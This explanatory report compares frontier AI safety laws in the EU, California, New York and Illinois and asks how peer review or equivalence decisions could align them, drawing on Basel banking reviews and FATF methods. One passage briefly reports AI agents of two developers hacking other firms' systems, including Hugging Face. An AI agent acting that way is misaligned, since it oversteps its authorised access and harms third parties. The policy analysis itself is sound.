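# Peer review and equivalence decisions as ways to align AI safety rules across countries

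## What peer review and equivalence are, and why AI safety rules raise the question

Peer review and equivalence decisions are two ways for governments to judge one another's rules. In a peer review, officials from several countries assess one country's rules using a common method. In an equivalence decision, one jurisdiction (a country, bloc or state that makes and enforces its own rules) finds that another's regime achieves the same results as its own, so it treats firms that comply with the other's rules as complying with its own. Aviation and anti-money-laundering officials have used such tools since the 1990s, and bank supervisors set up a formal peer review in 2012. Laws on the safety of the most advanced AI are newer. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own.

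A company that trains one large AI model and sells it everywhere faces several sets of safety rules. In the EU, providers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 3 percent of global turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a written policy for finding, testing and limiting severe risks) and to report serious incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day and goes further by requiring a yearly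 independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audit as the main difference from the other two states' laws.

The company cannot avoid any of this by choosing where to put its offices. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which includes practically every major developer in the world. The company will therefore report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. It will also deal with the Commission's AI Office in Brussels. Each of these authorities has to judge the same company and model for itself.

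### Why the differences matter

The most common complaint about differing AI rules is their cost. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a single "minimally burdensome national standard". The order contrasted this standard with "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

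For advanced AI, the complaint is only partly right, at least among the states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026, rewriting the RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text of SB 315) all cover models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. They all put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each lists ten items that a safety framework must describe, and the lists match almost word for word, so one document could probably serve for all three. The extra work comes from other requirements. Large developers must renew a disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, pay a share of both states' administrative costs, and hire the auditor that Illinois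 requires.

The gap between the states and the EU is wider. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026 to count about fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above the higher one. By those estimates, most models that trigger full safety duties in Europe trigger none under the state laws.

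Differences also give lawmakers a reason to weaken their own rules. Firms tell a government with stricter rules than its neighbours that it is driving business away. If each government responds by cutting back, all of them can end up with less protection than any of them wanted. New York is a partial example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025, which barred developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the ban, adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents the change as a move toward California's law. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety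 and transparency bill* attributes the retreat to pressure from the technology industry, but also quotes a supporter who welcomed the result as "a unified benchmark". The change could be both a concession to industry and a step toward a common standard.

Calling this a race to the bottom would overstate it. Illinois acted last of the three, matched New York's penalties and added an audit requirement. The usual pressure on governments to loosen rules is also weaker for AI than for finance. A bank mostly follows the capital rules of the country where it has its head office, so lenient rules there give it an advantage over rivals. An AI developer must follow the rules of each place where people use its models, so it gains little by moving. Developers can still lobby or threaten to withhold a product.

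Countries would have reason to care about each other's rules even if compliance cost nothing, because harm can cross borders. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other firms' systems, and the EU's AI Office began looking into both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the conduct. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that her example was the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When a developer trains and tests a model in California and the damage happens in Europe, Europeans depend on how well American authorities supervised that developer, which they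 cannot learn by reading the California statute.

### Five ways to deal with a difference

For example, from 2028 a large developer that sells in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, while California only requires it to disclose how it uses outside evaluators.

Harmonization would remove the difference by giving both states the same rule, either because one state copies the other or because a higher authority imposes a common text. CSIS describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that takes the second approach. It combines federal rules for advanced AI with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Once the states share a rule, nobody has to compare their texts, though two regulators can still enforce identical words very differently.

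Peer review leaves both laws in place. Suppose several governments had agreed on a standard requiring an outsider to check each developer's safety claims every year. Officials from New York, Brussels and London might then compare California's law with the standard and report a deviation, meaning a point on which domestic rules are weaker. They would also have to grade how much the missing audit matters in practice, which is harder. California could ignore their findings, because a peer review has no legal effect by itself. Its influence comes from publicity and from how other governments choose to respond to the grade.

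In an equivalence decision, one jurisdiction judges whether another's rules achieve what its own law does. Illinois officials, for example, would decide whether California's disclosure duties achieve what the audit Illinois requires achieves. If they did, a developer that complied in California would not need an auditor for Illinois. A jurisdiction can usually withdraw its decision. Illinois lawmakers have considered something close to this for foreign law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that a senator introduced in February 2026, offered developers a way to comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. SB 315, the law that Illinois enacted, accepts only federal rules as a substitute.

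Mutual recognition is an agreement in which each side accepts the other's rules, tests or certificates. Under such an agreement, California would accept an Illinois audit report as proof of good conduct, and Illinois would accept California's transparency reports. Each state judges the other during the negotiation. Afterwards the agreement binds both, so neither can reopen the question without a dispute.

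Under certification of jurisdictions, a standing body outside both states would judge whether a jurisdiction's whole regime meets a minimum standard. Other governments would attach consequences to the result, for instance by closing their markets to models from places without a certificate. If the standard included audits, California would fail, and every developer based there would face those consequences, including those that hire auditors voluntarily. Researchers have proposed an international AI organization that would work this way.

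### Four bodies with a record

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agrees minimum standards for the capital and liquid assets that banks hold. The standards have no legal force until each member writes them into its own law, and members write them differently. In 2012, after the global financial crisis, the Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to check how members apply the standards. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP*, the programme monitors whether members adopt the standards on time, compares national rules with the agreed text, and tests whether individual banks calculate their ratios consistently. The programme grades each jurisdiction it assesses on how its rules compare with the agreed text.

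The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its members review one another, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Reviewers rate technical compliance (whether a country has the required laws) separately from effectiveness (whether those laws achieve their purpose). That distinction will be hard to apply to AI because two of the four laws have not yet taken effect.

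The European Commission makes more equivalence decisions than any other body. Under various EU finance laws, it decides whether another country's regulation is equivalent, which can let that country's firms serve European clients on easier terms. Under EU data protection law, it makes similar findings, called adequacy decisions, which let companies send personal data to the country without extra safeguards. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it would be the obvious candidate to judge foreign AI regimes on Europe's behalf.

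The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for international flight. It audits governments rather than airlines, checking whether a country's aviation authority can oversee the carriers it licenses. Other countries may also make their own assessments. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, blocks new services by airlines from countries whose oversight it finds falls short.

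### A test of credibility

Any of these judgments can be a sham. Reviewers can go easy on an ally, and a government can declare a regime equivalent because it wants a trade deal. Here, a judgment is credible if an independent reviewer with the same evidence would reach the same result, and if the result would be revised when the facts change. A credible judgment can still be wrong, since reviewers could all get the same result from a checklist that measures nothing useful.

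Comparisons of AI laws can be wrong or out of date even when the reviewer has no stake in the result. CSIS gives 15 days as the usual deadline for reporting an incident under Illinois's SB 315, while the enacted law sets it at 72 hours. CSIS may have used an earlier draft, since its analysis stops in June 2026 and the governor signed the law in July, but a second reviewer with the final text would still report a different result. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing while New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature, judged New York stricter than California on enforcement, with a maximum penalty for a first violation ten times as high. That was accurate at the time, but within about six months the two maximums were equal, and any grade based on the old figure would have been out of date.

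Three American states have written something like the second part of the test into statute. California lets its emergency office designate federal laws whose incident-reporting rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer can then comply by following the federal rule. If that rule stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation, as must New York's office under its law. The Illinois clause is broader because a federal rule can stand in for the whole Act, not only for incident reporting, but the rule must also require independent audits. If those conditions lapse, the Illinois agency only has to issue updated guidance. None of the three laws sets a date for checking, so a federal agency could relax its rule and the designation would stand until somebody noticed.

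The first part of the test has less support, because none of the three laws defines "substantially equivalent". If a federal rule gave developers four days to report an incident, compared with New York's 72 hours, officials could disagree about whether that was close enough, and nothing in the statute would settle the disagreement.

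## The Basel procedure for reviewing national bank rules

Officials who disagree about whether two rules are "substantially equivalent" need an agreed way of comparing them. Bank supervisors have had one since the Basel Committee began the RCAP in 2012, and they have revised it several times. The latest version, the *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), covers the process from the questionnaire a government fills in about its own rules to the grade the Committee publishes about a year later. Much of it deals with how large a difference has to be before it counts, which the state AI laws leave open.

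### What a capital ratio measures

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, mostly from depositors, and partly with capital, which belongs to its owners. When borrowers default, the losses reduce capital first, and depositors are at risk only once it is gone. Supervisors therefore make banks hold capital in proportion to what they could lose. A government bond is safer than a loan to a restaurant, so a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. At the end of September 2026, South Korea's banks had an average total capital ratio of 16.02 percent, against a minimum of 11.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean banks' capital ratios rise for second straight quarter in Q3* (2026).

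The capital ratio can rise because capital grows or because risk-weighted assets shrink. The narrowest Korean ratio, which counts only common equity (roughly, shareholders' money), rose by 0.24 percentage points in the third quarter. Equity grew by 0.4 percent and risk-weighted assets fell by 1.3 percent, so about three quarters of the rise came from the fall in risk-weighted assets.

National rules can have the same effect. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and $200 billion of loans, which count as $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the Basel weights, so its capital ratio is 10 percent. Its government then lowers the weight on $40 billion of those loans from 75 to 50 percent. Risk-weighted assets fall to $90 billion and the ratio rises to 11.1 percent, though the bank has no more capital than before. It could pay $1 billion to its shareholders and still report 10 percent,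 while an identical bank under the Basel weights would have to keep the money to do so. A reviewer can measure the effect of this deviation from the standard in percentage points of the capital ratio.

### Preparing the review

Officials in the jurisdiction under review first compare their own rules with the standard, using a table sent by the Committee's permanent staff, the Secretariat. The Committee wants this done early so that the officials can start collecting data from banks before the outside assessors arrive.

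The Committee's Secretary General then picks a Team Leader, usually a Committee member or someone of similar rank. The Secretariat recruits an Assessment Team from the central banks and supervisors of other jurisdictions. A review of the rules on risk-weighted assets typically takes six assessors besides the leader. A separate Review Team of three or four people later checks the draft. The Secretariat must keep both teams independent of the jurisdiction under review, and the reviewers independent of the assessors.

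Before the assessment starts, the Team Leader and the jurisdiction agree on a scoping note that sets the standards under review, the timetable and a sample of banks. The sample should normally hold at least 60 percent of the assets of the banks that the standard covers. The assessors use these banks' figures to work out how much each deviation changes the reported ratios, but they do not inspect the banks. The jurisdiction therefore has a say in which banks supply the evidence, and it might prefer banks that make little use of a lenient rule. The Committee guards against this only mildly, by letting the Secretariat recommend different banks.

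| Months before publication | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14–12 | The Secretariat prepares the self-assessment table and sends it to the jurisdiction |
| 12–9 | The Secretary General chooses the Team Leader |
| 9 | The Secretariat and the Team Leader set up the Assessment Team and the Review Team |
| 9–6 | The Team Leader and the jurisdiction agree the scoping note |
| 8–6 | The jurisdiction returns its self-assessment |
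| 6–4 | The assessors compare the rules, agree preliminary findings and ask for more data |
| 4–3 | The jurisdiction answers, and receives a draft report with preliminary grades |
| 3–2.5 | The jurisdiction comments on the draft; the cut-off date for changes to its rules falls here |
| 2.5–1.5 | The Review Team reads the revised draft and comments |
| 1–0 | The Team Leader finalises the report; the Committee approves and publishes it |

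An assessment usually starts nine months before publication under the 2022 edition of the Basel Committee's *Handbook for Jurisdictional Assessments*, and twelve months before under the 2025 edition. The newer timetable begins with the Secretariat's work on the self-assessment, which the older one did not list.

### Comparing the texts

Two assessors cover each topic. The primary assessor compares the domestic rules with the Basel text line by line and sorts the provisions into those that clearly comply, those that are super-equivalent (stricter than the standard requires), and those that may fall short. Anything that does not clearly comply goes on a list of possible deviations. The secondary assessor then tries to shorten the list, for instance by removing provisions that are worded differently from Basel's but have the same practical effect.

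This division of labour saves time and guards well against false alarms, but it guards less well against omissions because the secondary assessor normally does not reread all the domestic rules. If the primary assessor overlooks a weak provision, the jurisdiction's self-assessment may be the only other place it could appear.

The Basel Committee tells assessors to put substance over form. A word-for-word comparison is only a starting point, because the content of a Basel provision may appear anywhere in the domestic rules. Assessors should ask whether a difference in wording would lead to a substantially different outcome, and how large its effect is compared with the findings of earlier reviews.

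Where the Basel text gives countries a choice, the report records what the country chose, but the assessors do not grade it. If a government explains why it departed from the standard, the report includes the explanation, but a good reason does not improve the grade. Assessors also do not check whether banks obey the rules or how well supervisors enforce them.

If a standard is unclear and the assessors cannot settle its meaning during the review, they may leave the issue out and refer it to the Committee. The Committee's later answer does not change the published grade, so a jurisdiction can keep a good grade even if the Committee interprets the standard in a way that the jurisdiction's rules do not meet.

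### Which documents count as rules

In some countries supervisors put their requirements into regulations. In others they rely heavily on circulars and guidelines, which banks obey even though a court might not enforce them. The Committee expects the key elements of its standards to be in laws and regulations, with guidance used only to clarify them. But assessors may count any document that is binding by law or in practice, and they test a document's status against seven criteria:

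1. It belongs to a clear and transparent hierarchy of legal instruments.
2. It is public and easy to find.
3. Supervisors have communicated it properly, and both they and the banks regard it as binding.
4. A court would probably uphold it, and precedents support that expectation.
5. Banks understand what happens if they ignore it, and the consequences are in practice the same as for breaking a law.
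6. Its language is clear and matches the standard in substance and spirit.
7. Its content should remain in force for the foreseeable future.

Assessors treat the third criterion as met if banks believe that ignoring the document would bring either a specific sanction or the regulator's general displeasure, so a guideline with no penalty attached could meet it. The criteria on courts and on permanence make it harder for a government to meet the standard with a letter that it could withdraw a month later.

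Once a team has judged a country's legal instruments, later teams can rely on its findings as long as the legal framework stays the same. Teams can also read draft rules, but a draft counts only if the government makes it final by the cut-off date.

A reviewer of AI laws would face this problem early, because companies write their own safety frameworks. The reviewer would have to separate what the law requires a developer to include in its framework from what the developer promises voluntarily.

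### How much a gap matters

The assessors send their list of possible deviations to the national authorities with questions and requests for data. They then hold talks, online or on site, mainly with the supervisors, but they may also meet finance ministry officials, accountants, rating agencies and banks. They can meet the banks without the domestic authorities present. These meetings help the assessors check that they have understood the rules and gather opinions on the size of a gap where figures are missing.

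Basel reviewers assess a deviation's materiality, or how much it matters in practice, by considering whether it may endanger financial stability or give a country's banks an unfair advantage abroad. A low risk weight could do either.

Assessors first divide the deviations into quantifiable and non-quantifiable ones. For a quantifiable deviation, they calculate its effect on the ratios that the sample banks report, as if the rules already applied in full. Where they lack direct figures, they estimate the effect from proxies such as the size of the loans affected or the number of banks in that line of business. For a non-quantifiable deviation, a country might leave out a requirement on how a bank's managers oversee its risk models or on publishing certain information. Assessors then use their judgment, considering how many banks the deviation affects and of what type, how far it could harm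 risk management or the measurement of capital, and whether the country has dropped the provision entirely or only in part.

Even the effects that can be measured cannot always be added together. Many large banks calculate risk weights with their own models, and the Basel rules set an output floor, which limits how far the results may fall below those of the standard formulas. Suppose the floor is 70 percent, a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of $80 billion, and the formulas in national law give $110 billion. The floor is then $77 billion and has no effect. Suppose also that two of the national formulas are too lenient, and that correcting either one would add $4 billion to the formula result. Correcting one raises the floor to $79.8 billion, still below $80 billion, so an assessor who tested the two deviations separately would find that neither matters. Correcting both raises the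 floor to $82.6 billion, and the bank's risk-weighted assets rise to the same amount. For the overall grade on these rules, assessors therefore remove all the deviations at once and measure the combined effect.

A deviation that is harmless now can become serious later. A lenient weight on a type of loan that few banks make would matter if that lending boomed. The Basel Committee therefore has assessors judge whether a deviation has a reasonable chance of becoming significant within three years. They describe realistic scenarios in which it would, estimate how likely those are, and look for structural features of the banking system that limit its effect now but might change. They also consider which banks it would affect most and how large the effect could be. When in doubt, they should take the conservative view. They must document their assumptions and calculations well enough for the Review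 Team to examine the analysis independently. This is similar to the first half of the credibility test set out earlier, that another reviewer with the same evidence should reach the same result.

Assessors must ignore changes that a government plans to make after the cut-off date, even if it has announced them, but they may consider the future effect of a law that it has already enacted.

### From gaps to grades

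Assessors grade the jurisdiction's rules on each component of the standard and then as a whole, using the same four-step scale. The rules are "compliant" if they do not deviate from the standard, or if the deviations together have no impact on financial stability or on fair competition between international banks. They are "largely compliant" if the combined impact is limited and "partially non-compliant" if it is significant. They are "non-compliant" if the impact is severe or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standard.

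Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Committee changed the name "for greater clarity", according to a note now on the cover of its *Assessment of Basel large exposures regulations* (2022), a review of Japan. The Committee also explains in its press releases where a grade falls on the scale. In December 2025, for example, it announced that British rules on stable funding and on large exposures were "largely compliant", and added that this was one notch below the highest grade (Basel Committee, 2025).

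The Handbook gives no percentages for "limited", "significant" and "severe", so two careful teams could rate the same drop in a capital ratio differently. The Committee tries to reduce this inconsistency by having teams compare their findings with earlier reviews and by limiting how they may use their judgment.

One of these limits is the order of work. The team first adds up the quantifiable deviations and derives a preliminary grade. It then considers the non-quantifiable ones, which can lower the grade or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Otherwise, a team could let the good reputation of a country's supervisors offset a bad number. A small gap remains because, when the team checks at the end that the grade fits its definition, the Handbook lets it introduce new considerations if it documents them, and does not state that these can only lower the grade.

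In a Basel review, stricter rules in one area do not make up for weaker rules in another. Suppose a country sets its minimum ratio two points above Basel's but halves the risk weight on mortgages. Its banks might well be safer than those of a neighbour that copied the standard exactly, but the country would still get the lower grade. That looks unfair, and it is a real defect for readers who only want to know which banking system is sounder. The Committee reasons that its standards are minimums, so exceeding one does not count as complying with another. The rule also spares assessors from deciding how much of one safeguard makes up for a lack of another. If the same rule applied to AI laws, Illinois could not use its yearly audit to excuse a weakness in, say, its incident reporting rules.

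The overall grade should also be at most one notch above the worst component. A country with one "partially non-compliant" component can expect "largely compliant" at best, however well it does elsewhere. Without this cap, many easy passes could hide one serious failure. The Basel Committee calls the cap a "soft expectation", and assessors may depart from it if they explain why. The same goes for the rest of the guidance, which assessors are to apply with "regulatory and supervisory common sense".

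The Committee automatically grades a jurisdiction "non-compliant" if it has not published final rules for every component that applies to it by a set deadline. Without this default, a government could avoid a bad grade by never publishing rules, and would look better than one that published weak rules. The deadline was 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio, a capital measure without risk weights, and is 1 January 2028 for the revised rules on risk-weighted assets. Once the jurisdiction publishes its final rules, the Committee changes the grade to "to be determined" until assessors have done a full review. Phase-in periods longer than Basel allows count as deviations, and assessors judge their materiality as of the same dates.

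The default could still affect several countries. The Basel Committee reports that, by the end of September 2026, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published all the rules they need for the final part of Basel III, the standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The rest have until January 2028. The Committee's figures exclude Russia, which has not updated its progress since 2021.

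### From draft to published report

The jurisdiction sees the draft report, with preliminary grades, about three months before publication. It can comment, and the final report includes its response in a separate section. The Committee wants the report to remain the experts' own rather than become "a matter of negotiation".

The cut-off date comes shortly afterwards, so a government has a few weeks after learning its likely grade to improve it by correcting its rules, which is called rectification. The corrected rule must be final by the cut-off date and should normally bind banks by then too, although assessors will accept a transition of up to six months. A government that needs longer can ask to postpone the date, usually by no more than three months. The Team Leader must then consider whether the change would be legally binding and make banks materially safer, and whether there is a specific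 local reason for the delay. Changes after the cut-off date do not affect the published findings, and the Committee leaves them for follow-up.

The Review Team then reads the draft and gives an opinion on whether the grades are proportionate to the deviations, supported by the analysis and consistent with earlier reviews. The Policy and Standards Group, the committee of officials that maintains the method, receives the draft without the grades, as the Committee decided in 2012 and 2014. The Handbook gives no reason for this, but people who settle questions of method without seeing the grades have less opportunity to adjust the method to fit them. Disputes can go to a Peer Review Board, which consists of the Committee's chair, the Policy and Standards Group's co-chairs and the Secretary General. If more than one of them has a conflict of interest, the Committee sets up a different board.

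The full Committee approves the report by consensus. The jurisdiction under review may comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. If some members still disagree, the report records their view in a footnote, so a single member can object publicly but cannot block the report.

After publication, deviations that are or might become material go on a list for a later team to re-examine. A government that improves its rules before then can ask for a better grade, and if the Secretariat and the Committee agree, they publish an updated report next to the original.

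The follow-up works less well when a country loosens its rules. Governments must report rule changes that follow up on a review, but early regrading starts with a request from the jurisdiction, and no government is likely to request a lower grade. A country that loosened a rule after a good review could keep its grade until assessors came back. This falls short of the second half of the credibility test, that a judgment should change when the facts do.

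### The United States in 2014

A jurisdiction's overall grade can be better than its grades on some components. The review of American capital rules is dated December 2014 and followed a preliminary version in October 2012 (Basel Committee, *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*, 2025). The assessors graded two components "materially non-compliant", as the third grade was then called, but graded the rules as a whole "largely compliant". The EU, reviewed the same month, was graded "materially non-compliant" overall.

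Under the one-notch guidance in the current Handbook, a jurisdiction with even one component at the third grade should not get an overall grade above "largely compliant". The United States therefore received the best overall grade that this guidance would normally allow.

A strict reading of the current definitions makes even an overall grade of "largely compliant" hard to explain when a component has the third grade. A component gets that grade when its deviations have a significant impact on financial stability or fair competition. The same deviations also count toward the overall grade, where the effects accumulate, so the total impact should be at least significant too. Yet the guidance allows an overall grade one notch better than the worst component. The definitions and the guidance are consistent only if assessors judge a component's gaps against its own part of the rulebook and the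 overall grade against the whole bank.

A hypothetical example shows how much the overall and component grades can differ. Suppose one kind of asset makes up 5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and national rules understate it by a fifth. The error is large within that component, but it lowers the bank's total risk-weighted assets by only 1 percent and raises a capital ratio of 12 percent to 12.12 percent. Korean banks' capital ratios rose by more than that in one quarter of 2026 just from the fall in their risk-weighted assets. A low component grade and a high overall grade would both be defensible, but anyone who saw only the overall grade would not learn about the understated assets. The component grades matter most for a country in this position, and they are the part newspapers are most likely to skip.

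The American grade has also stood for a long time. The Basel Committee lists four rounds of follow-up reports by the United States, from 2016 to 2019, but no follow-up assessment of American capital rules by other countries. Japan had its capital review in October 2012 and a follow-up assessment in December 2016. Officials from other countries will next grade American rules on risk-weighted assets in the second quarter of 2029, more than 14 years after the original report.

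### The leverage-ratio reviews of 2026

The first reviews under the new Handbook concern the leverage ratio, which is a bank's higher-quality capital, called Tier 1, divided by its total exposures. The exposures are not risk-weighted, so a bank cannot improve the ratio by moving into assets that the rules treat as safe. South Korea requires a ratio of at least 3 percent, according to *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026), an article in HuffPost's Korean edition.

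These reviews are smaller than the ones on risk-weighted assets. They have four graded components: the definitions and calculation, the measurement of exposures, the extra buffer for the world's most important banks, and disclosure. One team of four assessors and a leader usually covers several jurisdictions at once. That should make the grades easier to compare, since the same people read all the rules and decide what counts as a limited impact.

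The first round began in the last quarter of 2025 and covered Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The results came out in October 2026. Korea got the top grade, "compliant", overall and on every component, according to *한국 은행들 국제기준 완벽히 맞췄다* (박, 2026), a report in a Korean financial newspaper. According to the HuffPost headline, Korea scored higher than the United Kingdom and Canada, so neither of them got the top grade.

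Korea's capital rules were only "largely compliant" in 2016, and the new grade does not show that they have improved. It covers the leverage ratio, a separate and much simpler standard, and the Committee left the definition of capital out of the new reviews because earlier teams had already assessed it. The newspaper's headline, roughly translated as "Korean banks perfectly met the international standard", also wrongly credited the banks. The assessors graded Korea's rules and did not check whether any bank followed them.

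China, the EU, Indonesia and the United States are due to get their leverage-ratio reports in the second quarter of 2027, and the last group of countries a year later, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025). The reviews of risk-weighted assets need a separate team for each jurisdiction and will take until the second quarter of 2030, when Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye are due to get their reports. The Committee published most of the standards under review in December 2017, so those three countries will get their first grades on them more than 12 years later.

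## How to judge whether rules work in practice

Anyone who reviews another country's rules has to choose whether to grade the text, the supervision or the outcome. Grading the text means assessing the laws and binding guidance, which is all that Korea's top grade covered. Grading supervision means checking whether the responsible authority has the powers and staff it needs and uses them. Grading the outcome means checking how firms behave and whether the harm that the rules target becomes rarer.

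Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028. A reviewer could confirm that requirement in an afternoon by reading the law. To judge supervision, the reviewer would have to find out whether Illinois officials notice when an auditor is too close to its client, and what they do about a bad audit. To judge outcomes, the reviewer would ask whether developers fixed the weaknesses that auditors found, and whether severe incidents became less common. Illinois could pass the review of its text but fail on supervision and outcomes. California, which has no audit requirement, could do well on outcomes if its developers hired good auditors anyway.

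### Banks that assessed the same borrowers

Research that the Basel Committee published in 2013 gives an idea of what a review of the text leaves out.

A large bank that uses its own models estimates each borrower's probability of default and the share of the loan it would lose in a default. A Basel formula converts these estimates into a risk weight, which is proportional to the estimated loss share. If two banks estimate the same probability of default for a loan, a bank that expects to lose 45 cents of every defaulted dollar therefore gives it one and a half times the weight that a bank expecting to lose 30 cents does. Even if a country copies the Basel text word for word, its banks will still make these estimates themselves, because the text requires it.

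Published average risk weights cannot show how much banks' risk estimates differ, since a bank with safer borrowers should have lower weights. The Basel Committee therefore had many banks assess the same assets. Its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (January 2013) covered the securities and derivatives that banks hold for trading. In that study, 15 international banks calculated the risk of identical hypothetical portfolios. The Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (July 2013) covered loans and other assets that banks do not trade. It used supervisors' data from more than 100 major banks, and 32 large international banks also supplied their estimates for a common set of governments, banks and companies.

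Most of the variation among the 100 banks came from the kinds of assets they held, as the rules intend. In the exercise with 32 banks, variation also arose because the banks disagreed on how risky borrowers were, although they largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others. The Basel Committee calculated that this disagreement could move the reported capital ratios of some outlier banks by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a 10 percent benchmark.

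Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, and the benchmark puts its risk-weighted assets at $100 billion. If it used one outlier's estimates, it would count the same assets as $83 billion and report a capital ratio of 12 percent. If it used those of an outlier at the other end, it would count them as $125 billion and report 8 percent. A reviewer who only compared rulebooks might find nothing wrong in either case. These are the extremes, and most banks fell within a narrower range.

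The exercise measured consistency and could not show which banks were right. The banks' estimates of credit risk differed most for loans to governments and least for loans to companies. Governments rarely default, so banks have little data to correct a bad estimate. Severe AI accidents are rare too, so a reviewer who asked several developers to assess the same model might learn only that they disagree.

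The Basel Committee runs these studies separately from its country reviews. According to its *RCAP Thematic assessments*, by 2024 it was waiting for the latest Basel reforms to take full effect before checking banks' consistency again.

### How FATF grades laws and results

FATF gives each country one set of grades for its laws and another for its results. Under the methodology for the current round of reviews (FATF, 2022), assessors compare a country's laws, regulations and institutions with 40 recommendations. A country is "compliant" on a recommendation if they find no shortcomings, "largely compliant" if the shortcomings are minor, "partially compliant" if they are moderate and "non-compliant" if they are major. Assessors check a list of criteria for each recommendation, but they do not simply count how many the country meets, because one serious gap can justify the lowest grade and a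 gap in a little-used part of the financial system may hardly matter.

Assessors count only measures in force by the end of their visit. They do not count voluntary industry codes or non-binding guidance toward technical compliance, but may consider them when judging effectiveness. The same treatment would suit the voluntary promises in AI developers' safety frameworks.

Assessors judge effectiveness by grading eleven outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. For example, supervisors should oversee banks in proportion to the risks, criminals should be unable to hide behind companies with secret owners, and the authorities should prosecute money launderers and confiscate the proceeds. A "substantial" grade means that a country largely achieves the outcome but still needs moderate improvements.

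Despite their name, these outcomes mostly describe the work of supervisors and law enforcement, with some evidence about how firms behave. Assessors do not directly rate FATF's ultimate goal, which is to protect the financial system and the wider economy from dirty money. A country could therefore prosecute many launderers and score well on effectiveness while the amount of laundered money grew.

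The country being assessed has to prove that its system works. If it supplies no evidence, assessors must conclude that the system is not effective. Without this rule, a government could protect its grade by keeping poor records.

Unlike Basel assessors, FATF assessors may also let strengths in one area make up for weaknesses in another when they judge an outcome. In exceptional cases, even a country with weak laws can get credit for effectiveness, perhaps because it faces little risk or takes measures that FATF does not require. Assessors must then justify their decision in detail.

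Assessors still have to use a lot of judgment. FATF warns that assessing effectiveness is not a statistical exercise and that people can draw contradictory conclusions from the same raw data. Suppose a country's banks file twice as many reports of suspicious transactions as they did five years ago. The banks may have become more alert, crime may have increased, or the banks may be reporting everything to protect themselves. Assessors have to work out which explanation is right. FATF tells them to be particularly cautious about comparing the figures with those of other countries.

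Any such grade also needs an agreed list of results to look for. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), a critique of anti-money-laundering reviews, argued that nobody can properly assess a regime without explicit objectives. FATF has a list of eleven outcomes, but governments have not yet agreed on a comparable list for AI.

### From the first questionnaire to the plenary

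Under FATF's procedures for the current round (FATF 2022, since amended), the country under review submits information on its laws seven months before the visit and, about four months before it, evidence on how effective they are. FATF also asks other countries how well that country has cooperated with them, for example by answering requests for evidence. This is useful because the government under review does not control the answers. AI regulators could do the same once they have dealt with a few cross-border incidents together.

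The assessors then spend 13 to 16 working days in the country, including nine or ten days meeting with ministries, police, supervisors and private firms. They can meet firms without a government official present if they think an official would make people less open.

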